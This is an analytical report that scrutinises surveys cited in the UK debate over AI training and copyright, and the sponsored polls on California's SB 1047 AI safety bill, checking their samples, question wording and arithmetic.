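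Adding up the replies to separate surveys does not produce a sample of 10,000. Anyone who answered the Society of Authors' surveys in both 2024 and 2025, or an illustrator who belongs to two of the organisations, may be counted twice. Dividing 10,000 by 80,000 gives 12.5%, but this is not a response rate because some of the surveys also admitted non-members. For example, *Take part in ISM's AI and Copyright Survey for Musicians* (Dodgson, 2025) linked to a two-minute questionnaire open to "all musicians, composers and industry members".

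Pooling these surveys probably doesn't cancel out their errors, because in each one people with a grievance against AI had more reason to reply than people without one. If the surveys had different weaknesses, an error in one might offset an error in another. Valerie Vaz, a Labour MP, nevertheless described the result as "one of the most comprehensive studies" of its kind.

### The 99% who had their work scraped

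"Brave New World?" reports that 99% of creators had their work scraped (copied automatically from websites) without their consent. A summary by the law firm Wiggin presents the figure as a share of the roughly 10,000 creators surveyed.

The claim that 99% of the 10,000 people answered yes can hardly be right. It would mean that only about 100 answered no or did not know, or 150 if the organisations rounded up from 98.5%. The pool includes the 787 people who replied to the Society of Authors in January 2024. In the ALCS survey that summer, 77% of writers did not know whether AI companies had trained on their work. If a quarter of the Society's 787 respondents had been unsure, they would have numbered 197, which is more than the 150 possible in the whole pool. If the Society did not ask them the question, the 99% is not a share of all 10,000.

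The 99% figure must therefore come from a smaller group, or from a question that nearly everyone could answer. Neither Wiggin's summary nor the government's citation gives the question's wording, the number of respondents or the survey's date. The government credits the figure to the ISM, whose open survey of May 2025 may or may not be the source. Other surveys show how easily a number close to 99% can arise.

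| What the survey asked | Whose answers count | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Has an AI company trained on your work? | Everyone who replied to ALCS | 8% said yes and 77% did not know |
| Have you permitted AI companies to train on your work? | Everyone who replied to DACS, an artists' royalty society | 96% had not |
| Have you permitted AI companies to train on your work? | Only those who told ALCS that it had happened | 93% had not |

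DJS Research's *Almost nine in ten artists want the UK government to bring in* (2024), a summary of the DACS survey, reports that 96% of respondents had not given permission for AI companies to use their work. An artist whom no AI company has approached would give this answer whether or not anyone had copied her pictures. If a campaigner shortens the finding to "96% used without permission", it becomes a claim that the work was copied, which the answers don't show.

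The 93% is a share of only about 1,090 respondents, out of 13,574, who knew that AI companies had used their work. Publishers Weekly's *U.K. Authors Weigh In on AI Licensing in New Survey* reports that only 7% of this group had given permission, so about 1,010 had not. That is about one in thirteen of all the authors who replied. Either figure is accurate if its base is stated. Without the questionnaire, nobody can tell which of these routes led to the 99%.

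The claim may be close to the truth. Leading AI models need billions of texts and images, many from the open web. AI developers told a House of Lords inquiry in 2023 that they could not train such models without copyright material. They had an interest in saying so because they wanted a copyright exception, but they also knew what they had copied. If a photographer has thousands of pictures online, a scraper has probably copied some of them. That does not show that a developer trained on them, because developers remove duplicates and poor-quality items first.

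Creators have no way of knowing which works have gone into AI programs. Doran told the freelancers' meeting that campaigners don't know, and that "we're assuming it's all of them". If 99% of respondents make the same reasonable assumption, their answers add no evidence for it, but a count of web pages in a training dataset would.

### The artists who were unsure

The UK Government's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the impact assessment that Parliament had obtained, cites a survey by a collecting society for artists that gives a very different impression. In it, 22% of respondents said their work had been used for AI training and 63% were unsure. The footnote credits "DCMS", the culture department, but this is probably a mistake for DACS, the collecting society, whose report has the title given.

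The DACS survey's sample was no better. DACS ran the survey on SurveyMonkey at the end of 2023 and publicised it through its mailing list and social media. The Independent reported that DACS had shared the poll with all its members, some 180,000 people worldwide, and had received 1,000 replies. That is a response rate of about 0.6%. About 6% of the replies came from artists' representatives and heirs, and the link could have reached people outside the membership.

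DACS also had an interest in the outcome, because it manages rights for artists and pays them royalties. Its *New survey shows 89% of UK artists want the Government to better* used the results to recommend blanket licensing and levies. DACS also demanded that AI companies reveal what they train on, so a large share of unsure artists helped its campaign. It would therefore be wrong to treat the 63% as a finding that went against DACS's interest.

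The DACS figures are preferable because respondents could say they were unsure. Most artists had no way to find out what was in a training dataset, and most respondents said they were unsure. Because so many didn't know, the share whose work had gone into AI training could be anywhere from 22% to 85%, even if everyone who answered yes or no was right.

Only 59% of the novelists in the Cambridge survey of early 2025 said they knew that AI companies had used their work, even though the searchable database of pirated books came out while that survey was running. Creators have since learned more about training data, which might explain part of the gap between the two surveys, but it is hard to see how musicians, actors and photographers could have reached 99%.

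### How both figures entered the impact assessment

As the 99% figure spread, some accounts dropped its qualifications. One report in The Independent kept the word "said", but the newspaper's later *Urgent warning over GenAI causing a ‘creative jobs crisis’* stated that 99% of creatives "have had" their work scraped. IFOW, a research institute that studies work, more carefully described the finding as something most creatives believe. The figure also appears in Valerie Vaz MP's *Brave New World?*, an account of a 10 February 2026 round table on the report.

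Five weeks later the 99% figure appeared in the impact assessment. Officials kept the word "say", but cited the figure as an example of how "right holders and AI companies acknowledge the use of unlicensed material". "Acknowledge" fits AI companies describing their own copying, but a musician who suspects that a company has copied her songs can only allege it.

The 22% and 63% figures appear about a page later. Officials used the 99% figure to show that companies train on unlicensed work, and the DACS survey to show that creators struggle to find out whether this has happened to them. Both points are probably correct. But if most creators can't tell whether their work was used, 99% of them can't reliably report that it was, and the assessment doesn't explain this conflict. It also doesn't mention that the ISM was campaigning on the issue, although it notes the sponsor's interest when it cites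 a survey by a technology trade body.

The five organisations had hoped to get their report into the impact assessment, which included at least one figure from the report. The figure does not seem to have led to any decision, since the assessment chose no preferred option. But readers of the assessment would reasonably assume that someone in government had checked the survey question that produced the figure.

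### Affective mobilisation in practice

The creators' campaign is a clear example of affective mobilisation, the use of surveys and consultations to stir and display feeling, in this case anger at a theft. In her foreword to "Brave New World?", Kidron accused the government of presiding over "one of the greatest acts of theft in modern history". The photographers wrote of "industrial-scale theft" in their press release.

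Campaigners used the words "steal" and "theft" deliberately. At the freelancers' meeting, a member asked whether lobbyists were using them constantly, because he thought the government needed to hear them. Doran agreed that they had to keep pushing the point that "it is theft", and compared creators to David facing Goliath. It was less clear whether unlicensed training breaks the law. Most of it takes place abroad, and in March 2026 the government declined to comment on its legality and counted more than 70 copyright cases before the American courts.

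The organisations presented their evidence alongside calls to action. Posts by the Society of Authors linked to the report and urged followers to "write to your MP today". The Freelance suggested that readers send their MP a copy before the government reported on 18 March. Doran said this works because MPs have to reply to constituents, and an MP who gets hundreds of similar emails will take the matter to ministers. She said the association runs surveys for the same reason, "so we can push it back on government".

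None of this is improper, but it affects the results. When people expect their answers to be used in a campaign, those with a loss to report have more reason to respond, and nobody has much reason to admit doubt. Doran was pleased that 100% of her members wanted transparency from AI companies, but that figure covers only the members who replied. Such unanimity suggests that hardly any photographer could object to what the question proposed, or that the few who might have objected didn't reply.

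Campaigning can also make an organisation careless with its own results. The Association of Photographers surveyed its members again in January 2026, and its press release, *Brave New World?* (2026), said that "income is down by 142%", although income can't fall by more than 100%. The figure was the rise in the average loss that photographers attributed to AI, from about £14,400 to £34,900, according to Videomaker's *Survey shows that 58% of photographers have lost commissioned work to generative*. PetaPixel's *58% of Photographers Have Lost Work to Generative AI* (2026) says that the 600 or so members who replied, a fifth of the total, reported a 10% rise in income.

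The estimates of total losses are no more reliable. 1854 Photography's *It is time for image-makers to get organised to protect themselves* reports that in 2025 the association put its members' combined loss at £43.2 million. That is the average loss of £14,400 multiplied by all 3,000 members, including students, agents and affiliated businesses. For 2026 PetaPixel presents a total of £1,012 million as the members' loss, but the sum works only for a much larger group. The press release estimates that Britain has about 50,000 professional photographers, and 58% of 50,000, multiplied by £34,900, is £1,012 million. If that is how the association reached the total, it assumed that photographers who had never seen the questionnaire lost work as often, and lost as much, as the members who answered it. The average loss rose 2.4-fold between the two surveys, but the total rose 23-fold, mainly because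 it now covered a different population.

Despite these errors, one result in the photographers' survey is hard to explain unless the anger was real. Respondents had sharply reduced the number of pictures they displayed on their own websites, and the association thought the most likely reason was fear of scraping. The size of the fall is uncertain, since the press release gives 46% while the averages in Videomaker's report, 14,000 pictures and then 9,000, imply 36%. But clients find photographers through their websites, so a photographer who takes pictures down risks losing work. That makes it better evidence of strong feeling than agreeing with a statement in a questionnaire.

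Equity's ballot is better evidence of how strongly performers felt. The union balloted the 7,732 actors, stunt performers and dancers who had worked since 2021 under its agreement with Pact, the producers' trade body. Turnout was 75.1%, according to IBC, which covers the broadcasting industry. Equity knew exactly whom it had asked, and only a quarter of them didn't vote, whereas the views of more than 99% of DACS's members are unknown. Voting also took performers a step towards industrial action, because Equity planned to hold a formal strike ballot if Pact refused its terms on AI. The turnout shows that most of them would act together over AI, though not how many had lost work.

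The consultation is weaker evidence of strong feeling, because a template makes it easy to reply, but it does show that the campaign could organise. Within ten weeks the campaign helped to bring in thousands of responses on a technical point of copyright law, and national newspapers carried its "Make it fair" message on their front pages on the same day. Doran recalled that ministers and officials had not expected creators and news publishers to work together. A government can learn from a campaign whether a policy will meet determined opposition, even if all the percentages the campaign publishes are wrong.

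Organisers could remove some of the bias from their surveys without making their campaigns less energetic. In its 2026 invitation, *AI and the Future of Illustration*, the Association of Illustrators sought replies from illustrators whom AI had affected "directly, indirectly, or not at all". This is better than appealing only to people AI has harmed. But the association also said that the answers would inform campaigning, asked people to pass the link around, and promised that "the more illustrators respond, the stronger the evidence becomes". That promise holds only if the extra respondents aren't just more of the same kind of people. Because the link spread through informal networks, the association can't work out what share of those who saw it replied.

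### Why the government dropped the opt-out plan

On 18 March 2026 the government announced that it no longer preferred a copyright exception with an opt-out. It cited strong views in the consultation, gaps in the evidence, and rapid change in the AI sector and abroad. It had limited evidence on how copyright affects AI development in Britain, and it doubted that reform would attract much investment. It also wanted to see how the American court cases were decided and how the growing market for licences developed.

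The government did not adopt the option that 88% of online respondents had chosen, or any other. Instead, it proposed to gather more evidence. Its other decisions only partly followed the majority.

| Issue | What most respondents wanted | What the government proposed in March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Exception with an opt-out | Rejection | No longer its preferred option |
| Licensing in all cases | Adoption (88% of online answers) | No preferred option and more research |
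| Disclosure of training data | AI developers should disclose their sources | Voluntary best practice first, perhaps legislation later |
| Copyright in works that a computer makes without a human author | Abolition | Abolition |

Respondents got what they wanted when they opposed a new exception and an old protection that nobody had shown to be useful. They got less when they asked for new duties on AI companies. The impact assessment had warned that compulsory licensing might lead some foreign developers to delay releasing their models in Britain or to withdraw. Four decisions are too few to establish a rule, but they show that officials did not simply follow the majority of responses.

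It is much harder to say how far the consultation changed the government's mind. The government listed strong views first among its reasons but did not say how much each reason counted. The 11,520 responses came at the same time as the newspaper campaign, the repeated votes in the Lords and the doubts of some AI developers, and any of these might have been enough. Nor can anyone outside government tell whether officials responded to the number of objections or to the practical case against the opt-out, because the letters that raised the objections also made that case. If ministers had already decided to back down, they would also have had good reason to credit the public, because listening to a consultation looks better than admitting that a plan was weak.

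"Brave New World?" has the weakest claim to have caused the change. Doran, who had every reason to credit the campaign, recalls that Chris Bryant, the minister in charge, realised around July 2025 that the opt-out plan would not work. If her dating is right, that was six months before the report and its 99% figure appeared.

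## Surveys commissioned by technology companies and their trade bodies

The UK Government's impact assessment of March 2026 cites three surveys commissioned by technology companies or their trade bodies, alongside the claim that 99% of creators had their work scraped. These surveys need the same checks on who answered, what the pollster asked and how the sponsor interpreted the results.

### A poll of 500 people who work in AI

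The Computer and Communications Industry Association (CCIA) is a trade body whose members include Amazon and Google. It wants Britain to let companies mine publicly available works for commercial purposes without a licence. In spring 2025 it hired the polling company J L Partners to survey 500 developers, investors and others working in British AI.

CCIA's *UK AI Ecosystem Poll Shows The Importance Of Copyright And AI Regulation* (2025) does not explain how J L Partners found its 500 respondents, or how many of them were investors. A random sample of 500 from the roughly 86,000 people employed in the British AI sector would have a margin of error of about 4 points, but nothing in the release suggests that the sample was random. Even a representative sample would consist largely of people who stand to gain from a copyright exception.

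In the poll, 99% said AI development relied on mining publicly available data, and 58% said it was "very reliant". Europe Economics' *Estimating the impact on investment of a commercial TDM exception* (2025), a later report for the same trade body, describes the 99% as those who said it was reliant "to some extent". The press release left out that qualification. The 99% therefore includes anyone who thought developers needed even a little public data.

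These respondents were better placed to know the answer than the musicians and actors whom creators' organisations had asked about scraping. If anything, their answer supports the creators' claim that AI companies copy what they find online. But public data includes official statistics and out-of-copyright books, so the 99% figure does not show how much developers need copyright works they have no licence for.

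The poll also found that 83% thought a transparency rule was likely to delay AI services or features in Britain. The rule it described would require developers to disclose their data sources and explain how those sources contribute to training. The second duty is much harder to meet, and respondents could not accept one and reject the other. Of the 83%, 36% (30% of the whole sample) expected delays to "many" services.

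Developers' behaviour elsewhere offers mixed support for this forecast. Meta cancelled the European release of one of its Llama models in 2024 and blamed unpredictable regulation. However, the impact assessment found no cases of developers withdrawing models in response to the EU's transparency requirements.

CCIA published the poll on 1 May 2025, while the Lords were trying to make AI companies disclose their training data. The head of its London office used the release to urge the government to reject the Lords' amendments. Creators' organisations used their surveys in the same way.

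Another question combined two claims. If Britain did not match the protection for data mining in the EU, the US and Japan, 76% thought this would be an important signal and that the sector would likely reconsider whether Britain was competitive. When Public First, a research company, later quoted the poll in a report for Microsoft, it changed this forecast about the sector into a statement of the respondents' own plans, writing that they "would likely reconsider the UK as a destination for AI investments".

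Regulation looks less important when firms give their own reasons for leaving. The impact assessment cites a survey by Tech Nation, an organisation that supports start-ups, in which about one in three UK AI start-ups said they were considering relocating. Over 25% gave better funding or a larger market as a main reason, and over 10% cited the regulatory environment, of which copyright is only one part.

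### How the poll became an estimate of lost investment

Europe Economics, a consultancy, used the poll, which it called an "expert survey", to estimate how much investment Britain would lose without an exception. On average, respondents thought that 67.5% of the tasks in AI investment relied on public data that copyright might protect, and that 59.6% of the tasks would still take place in Britain without legal protection for data mining. The consultancy concluded that 40% would leave.

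Before asking the second question, J L Partners told respondents that firms would be "unable to train on publicly-available data without a risk" of breaching copyright law. This gave respondents a reason to expect departures. The statement also roughly described existing British law, under which the tasks in question were already taking place. Europe Economics argues that some firms may have invested because they expected an exception, and would leave if ministers ruled it out. That is possible, but the published results do not show how many firms invested for that reason.

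The consultancy put British AI investment that depends on data mining at $3.2 billion in 2024. With an exception, it expected $4.3 billion in 2025. Without one, investment would either stay at $3.2 billion or fall by 40% to $1.9 billion, so the loss would be between $1.1 billion and $2.4 billion. The $1.1 billion estimate assumes that growth would stop completely, and the additional $1.3 billion in the higher estimate comes from the respondents' guess. If they had guessed that 80% of the tasks would stay, the highest estimate of the loss would be about $1.8 billion.

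The British AI sector's contribution to the economy more than doubled in 2024, to £12 billion, without a commercial exception. Although this figure measures output rather than investment, it is a reason to doubt that growth depends on changing the law.

### Delayed launches in Britain and the EU

ACT | The App Association represents small technology firms. Its press release, *EU-style Tech Regulations Set Back UK and European Startups and SMEs*, reports that 58% of developers in the EU and Britain had "regulation-driven" launch delays. ACT aimed the release at American lawmakers, and its president urged them to avoid "a culture of compliance".

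The survey provides little evidence about copyright. Semafor's *Europe’s AI rules slow tech startups while US speeds ahead, report finds* reports that a third of European developers had removed or downgraded features to comply with rules, but mainly because of data handling and safety checks. Another 60% had made no such changes.

The 58% also combines developers in the EU, which had passed its AI Act, with developers in Britain, which had no equivalent. If a third of the developers were British, and 70% of those in the EU had delayed a launch, the British figure would be 34%.

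### How many businesses mine data

Microsoft commissioned Public First to find out how many British firms mine data and what a change in the law would be worth. Public First surveyed over 1,000 businesses through online panels. Its general sample had 526 respondents, all at director level or above, at firms with at least one other employee. The rest came from extra samples in finance and life sciences.

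Public First was careful about what it counted as data mining. In the general sample, 91% of firms analysed data in some way, and 47% said they mined data when shown a broad definition. Public First counted only the 19% that used specialised tools, which excluded firms that only looked for patterns in Excel. It also published the definition and explained each step.

However, 19% is probably too high for British firms as a whole. Micro, small, medium and large firms each made up about a quarter of the sample, but micro-businesses, which have one to nine employees, were 81.4% of British employers in 2024, according to the Enterprise Research Centre's *Understanding micro-businesses* (2025). Pollsters have a good reason to over-represent large firms, because a proportionate sample would contain hardly any, as the UK government's *UK Business Data Survey 2026* (2026) explains. But they then have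 to weight the answers to produce a national figure. Public First weighted its results for non-technology firms in another business poll, described in Bezalel's *New polling for TechUK* (2026), but its data-mining report mentions only quotas.

The published figures suggest that Public First did not weight its 19% figure for the use of specialised tools by firm size. These tools were in use at 13% of small firms, 26% of medium firms and 35% of large ones. If the sample had equal numbers of firms in each of the four size groups, an unweighted 19% implies that only about 2% of micro-businesses used them. Giving micro-businesses their real share of employers, and treating all other firms as small, then produces a national figure of about 4%. If Public First's "small" group included micro-businesses, the national figure would be about 13%. For a properly weighted figure to reach 19%, micro-businesses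 would have to use these tools more than small firms do, but Public First found that use rises with firm size.

Public First also claimed that the 19% was equivalent to "over 1 million UK businesses", more than all the businesses in London. That is 19% of the roughly 5.5 million businesses in Britain, but the survey had excluded the 4.1 million or so that employ nobody. Of the remaining 1.4 million, 19% is about 270,000 and 4% is 56,000. The Association of Photographers seems to have made the same mistake in its 2026 estimate of total losses.

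Of the firms that mined data, 39% cited legal risks as a barrier to further AI adoption. If this figure comes from the general sample, that is about 39 firms out of 100. The report's conclusion rounds it up to "almost half". *Why text and data mining matters for Britain’s businesses* (Ross, 2026), Public First's own summary, changes "legal risks" to "legal uncertainty", which fits better with the call for a new law.

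### Why one survey implies 7% and another finds 1%

If 19% of firms mine data and 39% of those cite legal risk, about 7% of all firms do both. The impact assessment reports the 39% straight after an Office for National Statistics (ONS) finding that copyright-related legal risk had prevented or delayed AI adoption at about 1% of businesses.

The ONS sends its business survey to a sample of about 39,000 firms. In the December 2025 questionnaire, it asked firms to choose from a list of factors that had prevented or delayed their adoption of AI in the previous three months. About 3% chose concerns about government regulations or industry standards. Of those, 37% then chose copyright-related legal risk from a second list, equivalent to 1.1% of all firms. The second list had separate entries for data protection, other intellectual property and the rules of the firm's own sector.

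Public First's sample had too many large firms and its question covered all legal risks, which could explain the whole gap between the surveys.

| Calculation | Share of firms |
|---|---|
| Public First as published (39% of 19%) | 7.4% |
| With firm sizes closer to their real proportions (39% of 4% to 13%) | 1.6% to 5.1% |
| Counting only copyright (37% of the line above) | 0.6% to 1.9% |
| ONS | 1.1% |

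These adjustments are rough because they assume that small firms that mine data worry about the law as often as large ones, and that copyright makes up the same share of legal worries in both surveys. But they show that the results could differ this much even if nobody exaggerated to please Microsoft.

Other differences could bias the comparison in either direction. The 7% leaves out firms that worry about the law but do not mine data, so it could be too low as a measure of legal worry. Public First asked about a barrier to further adoption, which is easier to report than an actual delay in the last three months. The ONS (2026) said in reply to an information request that its survey excludes finance and insurance. About a tenth of Public First's general sample worked in that sector, where a third of firms mined data. Removing the sector would lower the 19% to about 17%.

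The 1% may also be too low. A firm's answer on copyright counted only if it had first chosen regulation from the first list, and a director who fears a lawsuit from a photographer may not think of that as regulation. Three quarters of British firms were not using AI, so many had not used it enough to encounter a copyright problem. The ONS's *Business insights and impact on the UK economy* (2026) also advises caution with these figures, which are still in development.

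Official surveys can disagree just as much. The UK government's *AI Adoption Research* surveyed 3,500 businesses by telephone in early 2025. The impact assessment reports that regulation had prevented AI adoption at 28% of businesses in that survey, about nine times the 3% in the ONS survey. By coincidence, 28% of firms also told Public First that legal and regulatory risk was likely to hold back their investment in AI.

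The ONS figure is the better starting point for an official who wants to know how many firms copyright is holding back now. Public First's 39% is more useful for finding out whether firms that already mine data worry about the law. Neither figure measures how much output Britain loses, which could depend on a few large firms.

### Which surveys officials questioned

Officials treated the technology surveys more sceptically than the creators' surveys, though not consistently.

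| Evidence in the impact assessment | Warning that officials gave |
|---|---|
| CCIA: 83% expect a transparency rule to cause delays | CCIA's members largely support an exception |
| Europe Economics: the present law would limit investment | None, though they named CCIA as the sponsor |
| ACT: nearly 60% of developers report launch delays | It is unclear whether copyright was the reason |
| ACT: six in ten small technology firms face delayed access to leading AI models | None |
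| Public First: 39% of firms that mine data cite legal risks | It is unclear how far copyright was the reason |
| Independent Society of Musicians: 99% of creators report scraping | None |
| DACS: 22% of artists report AI training on their work and 63% are unsure | None, though they described the sponsor as a collecting society |

This does not prove that officials favoured creators. They used the creators' figures as background on problems they already accepted. They used the technology surveys as evidence for disputed claims about harm to the economy, which needed more scrutiny. But the doubtful 99% figure also needed a warning.

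The two ACT results come from the same survey, yet officials doubted one and presented the other as evidence that "regulation has delayed AI adoption". None of their warnings concerned how pollsters had found respondents. They noted in the assessment that CCIA's members want an exception, but did not mention that CCIA's release does not explain its sampling or that large firms made up about a quarter of Public First's general sample.

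Officials also seem to have misread one of Public First's results. In Public First's report, 74% of firms that mine data called external data essential, and 59% said the same of internal data. The officials' assessment instead gives 59% as the share of firms that considered external data more important than internal data. Officials also shortened the demanding rule in the CCIA poll to "a transparency requirement", although elsewhere they distinguished between brief summaries of training data, which they thought feasible, and a list of every work, which they thought might not be.

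### Adobe's survey of creative workers

Adobe, which sells design software with built-in AI tools, published *How Creatives are thinking about AI* in June 2026, too late for the impact assessment. The survey covers nearly 2,000 designers, illustrators, photographers, video workers and independent creators in the US, Britain and Japan. Its first finding is titled "The undecided majority", which sounds very different from the creators' organisations' reports of theft and lost work.

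The "majority" is a group Adobe calls the "pragmatic middle", which is the largest of four groups but makes up only 41% of respondents. Its members don't seem very undecided about whether AI is useful, since 86% of them said it had been positive for their work. Combining the published figures for all four groups suggests that between 76% and 86% of all respondents thought so. Adobe describes the middle group as "still reachable", as a company would describe potential customers.

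Adobe's choice of respondents probably made the results more favourable to AI. The survey screened out anyone who was not at all familiar with AI, and the report doesn't give the number of people excluded or describe how the fieldwork company recruited respondents. Combining three countries also hides differences between them. Half of American creative professionals were excited about AI, compared with 36% in Britain and 30% in Japan. Among British video professionals, 40% were sceptical of AI or against it.

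The survey does not contradict the creators' organisations on lost work, because the report gives no figures for lost commissions or income. A photographer may find that AI speeds up editing and still lose clients who now generate their own pictures. The two sides' surveys agree on training without consent, which 92% of Adobe's middle group and 97% of its most sceptical group opposed. Opposition was less intense than those figures suggest, since 48% of illustrators and 32% of video professionals strongly agreed that companies should not train on artists' work without consent. This result suits Adobe too, because it promotes its own image models as trained on licensed material.

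### Criticism from the other side

Interested organisations have good reason to look for faults in their opponents' surveys. BEUC, which represents European consumer groups, published a survey in 2020 and used it to argue that consumers did not trust AI. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank that opposes heavy regulation of AI, criticised the survey on four grounds. The think tank belongs to a foundation that receives money from technology companies.

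In *Opaque Poll That Negatively Frames AI Will Scare Europeans and Harm Progress*, Chivot first criticises BEUC's survey for having no benchmarks. It asked about bad service from automated systems but not from human staff, and about a right to refuse automated decisions but not whether people would pay more to use that right. The criticism is fair, because the survey can't show that automation makes service worse without a comparison, and most people will accept a right that seems to cost nothing. The CCIA poll has a similar weakness because its published results cover copyright but not energy costs or funding.

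Chivot's second objection is that people gave opinions on technology they had not used. About 40% reported bad service from automated customer support, though only about 15% had used it. These figures conflict if the 40% is a share of all respondents, but not if it is a share of users, which would be about 6% of all respondents. BEUC therefore needed to state whom the 40% covered. Chivot also objects that BEUC asked people whether existing law was adequate when only 9% felt well informed about AI. Their answers are poor evidence about the law, but people don't need technical knowledge to report whether they trust it.

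The third complaint, that BEUC shared the full results only with its member organisations, is the strongest. BEUC could have settled the question about the 40% by publishing the results, and it had received EU money for the work.

Chivot's last and weakest point is that low trust suggests the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, is not working. One survey can't show whether trust rose or fell after the law took effect, or what it would have been without the law. The argument repeats the fault in Chivot's first criticism of BEUC, drawing a conclusion from a single figure with nothing to compare it with.

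Rights holders have in turn attacked the technology side's evidence. The Copyright Agency's *New UK report finds tech companies’ economic modelling defective* (2026) publicises a critique of three reports from supporters of a copyright exception. The agency has an interest in the outcome because it collects licence fees for authors and publishers. One criticism is that the reports' economic models ignore the growing market for AI licences. This is a fair objection to Public First's estimate that compulsory licensing could cost the economy £220 billion a year by 2035. Public First acknowledges that its model leaves out any rise in licensing income, but still asserts that other gains are unlikely to make up for the loss.

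## Six polls on one California AI bill

California's Senate Bill 1047, the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*, would have required companies that spent more than $100 million on training an AI model to take reasonable care to prevent catastrophes such as biological attacks. The state's Attorney General could have sued companies that did not. Both houses of the Legislature passed the bill in August 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September.

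Organisations on both sides polled Californians before the veto. California allows outside groups to formally co-sponsor bills, and the Center for AI Safety co-sponsored this one. Its lobbying arm commissioned David Binder Research's *California Likely Voter Survey* (2024). The AI Policy Institute (AIPI) campaigns for regulation and describes its mission as helping to "pressure lawmakers to take action". It ran three polls alone, and The American Prospect reported on the last one on the day of the Assembly vote. AIPI then ran a fourth with Dean Ball, a critic of the bill at the Mercatus Center, a research centre at George Mason University. The California Chamber of Commerce, which opposed the bill, hired the polling firm Bold Decision.

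| Sponsor | Dates in 2024 | Sample | Support | Oppose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Center for AI Safety's lobbying arm | 18–22 May | 800 likely voters from the voter file, by phone, text and email | 77% | Not published |
| AIPI | 9 July | 1,000 Californians, web panels | 59% | 20% |
| AIPI | 4–5 August | 1,000 voters, online | 65% | 25% |
| California Chamber of Commerce | 9–12 August | 1,005 likely voters, online | 28% | 46% |
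| AIPI | Late August | Statewide | 70% | – |
| AIPI with Dean Ball | 13–14 September | 1,018 likely voters, web panels | 62% | 25% |

Support in the Chamber's poll was 34 points lower than in the jointly worded one. If both had been simple random samples, the margin of error for the difference would have been

1.96 × √(0.28 × 0.72 / 1,005 + 0.62 × 0.38 / 1,018) ≈ 0.041

or about 4 points. Neither pollster described a random draw, so the formula is only a guide, but a gap eight times as large needs another explanation.

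Timing can't explain the gap, because AIPI found 65% support only four days before the Chamber's pollster started its survey. The Chamber's poll also offered a "neutral" answer, which 26% chose, but that makes little difference. Among people who took a side, support was 38% in the Chamber's poll and 71% in the joint one.

### The wording, phrase by phrase

The wording is the most likely cause. Four of the questions described the bill like this:

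| | Center for AI Safety's lobbying arm | AIPI, July | Chamber of Commerce | AIPI with Ball |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who must comply | Developers of the "most powerful AI systems" | "companies that develop advanced AI" | "small startup companies" | "developers of large AI models" |
| What they must do | "test for safety risks" | "conduct safety tests" | Implement "orders from state bureaucrats" | Safety protocols, audits and certification |
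| What happens if they don't | The Attorney General could hold them "accountable" | "liability" for catastrophic harm | "tens of millions of dollars in fines" | "civil actions for violations" |
| Case for the bill | Testing could reveal a risk of catastrophe | Cyberattacks and biological weapons | None | Cyberattacks and biological weapons |
| Case against | None | Red tape, lost innovation, harm to small developers | Companies, investment and jobs would leave | Harm to open-source AI, more concentrated power |

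The Binder poll had the best sample of the six, because its pollster picked names from records of registered voters and interviewed in English and Spanish. It also reported the highest support, but its question listed three possible disasters and no objection. When the pollster supplied more information about the proposal, support rose to 82%. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #40* quoted the 82% figure.

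Economic Security Project Action, another co-sponsor, then commissioned YouGov to poll 1,136 voters nationally. Its *New YouGov National Poll Shows 80% Support for SB 1047* (2024) reports that 80% wanted Newsom to sign the bill and that the results "echo" the Binder poll. The two questions described the bill in almost identical words, so the agreement mainly shows that one description gets similar answers in two places. Fortune (2024) cited a YouGov figure of nearly 80% in its report on the veto.

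AIPI's July question presented arguments from both sides, but AIPI wrote them itself. In the question, opponents worry about small developers and red tape, as real opponents did, but they also accuse supporters of "fear mongering", an insult that gives an undecided voter no reason to oppose the bill. A Democratic strategist with no connection to the bill told The American Prospect that AIPI's choice of arguments was open to dispute, but that its question was much fairer than the Chamber's.

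The Chamber did not mention safety in its question, and the question before it encouraged opposition by emphasising AI's economic benefits. According to the pollster's memo, *California Statewide Survey regarding AI* (Rosenblatt, 2024), respondents first read that AI could bring California $400 billion in investment and up to 11 million new jobs within five years. California had roughly 18 million payroll jobs at the time, so 11 million more would have been a rise of about 60%. Respondents then said how important it was for the state to lead the industry, and 80% called it very or somewhat important. They next read about a law that might drive companies away, but fewer than half opposed it.

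Rosenblatt also wrote that voters "express great concern" that such laws would hurt innovation and jobs. The pollster did not ask voters what concerned them in any of the memo's five questions, but raised the worry about jobs and then asked whether they supported the bill.

Adding a condition to a question can also change the result. Asked where AI safety policy is best addressed, 51% of the Chamber's respondents chose the federal level and 25% the state level. In the joint poll, 47% thought California should take the lead if Congress remained inactive, and 34% wanted only federal rules. Both results may be accurate, because a voter could prefer a federal law but still want a state law until one passes.

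### Whether the Chamber described the bill correctly

The Chamber told The American Prospect that its question came directly from language in the bill. The California Legislature's 3 July text of the bill, which was current when the Chamber polled, supports only part of that claim.

The bill did allow fines of up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train a company's model for a first violation, and up to 30% for later ones. For a model that cost $100 million to train, those limits would be $10 million and $30 million. But most small companies could not have faced fines this large. A first fine of $20 million would require at least $200 million of spending on computing, and few people would call a company with that budget a small start-up.

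The July text could have applied to smaller firms in one way. It covered companies that fine-tuned a large model (trained an existing model further) using at least 3 × 10²⁵ computing operations, with no minimum cost. If 10²⁶ operations, the main threshold, cost $100 million, that much fine-tuning would have cost about $30 million, and less as computing got cheaper. Legislators later added a $10 million minimum. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California’s AI safety bill* (2024) calls the claim that the bill directly applied to start-ups potentially its most widespread misrepresentation. That criticism is right for the final bill and nearly right for the July text.

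The phrase "orders from state bureaucrats" is harder to defend. Developers would have written their own safety protocols and would only have had to "consider" guidance from a new Frontier Model Division. The fines would have been for breaking duties set out in the bill itself. Calling the division a "new California state regulatory agency" was imprecise, since it would have been part of an existing agency, but it would have been a new public body.

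The California Chamber of Commerce introduced the claim that companies would leave with "some say". Soon afterwards, its *AI Models Bill Will Hurt Economy/Industry, Study Concludes* (2024) publicised a forecast by Encina Advisors that substantial parts of the state's AI industry would close or leave. However, The American Prospect pointed out that the bill covered anyone doing business in California, so a company could not have escaped it just by moving its offices.

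The Chamber's critics made a smaller mistake. The American Prospect objected that the state could sue only if a model had caused harm or imminently threatened public safety. But the bill's July text allowed fines without any harm, and legislators restricted them only after the Chamber had finished polling. State Senator Scott Wiener, the bill's author, said the question described "a made-up bill no one is authoring". His criticism is fair about the start-ups and the bureaucrats but not about the fines.

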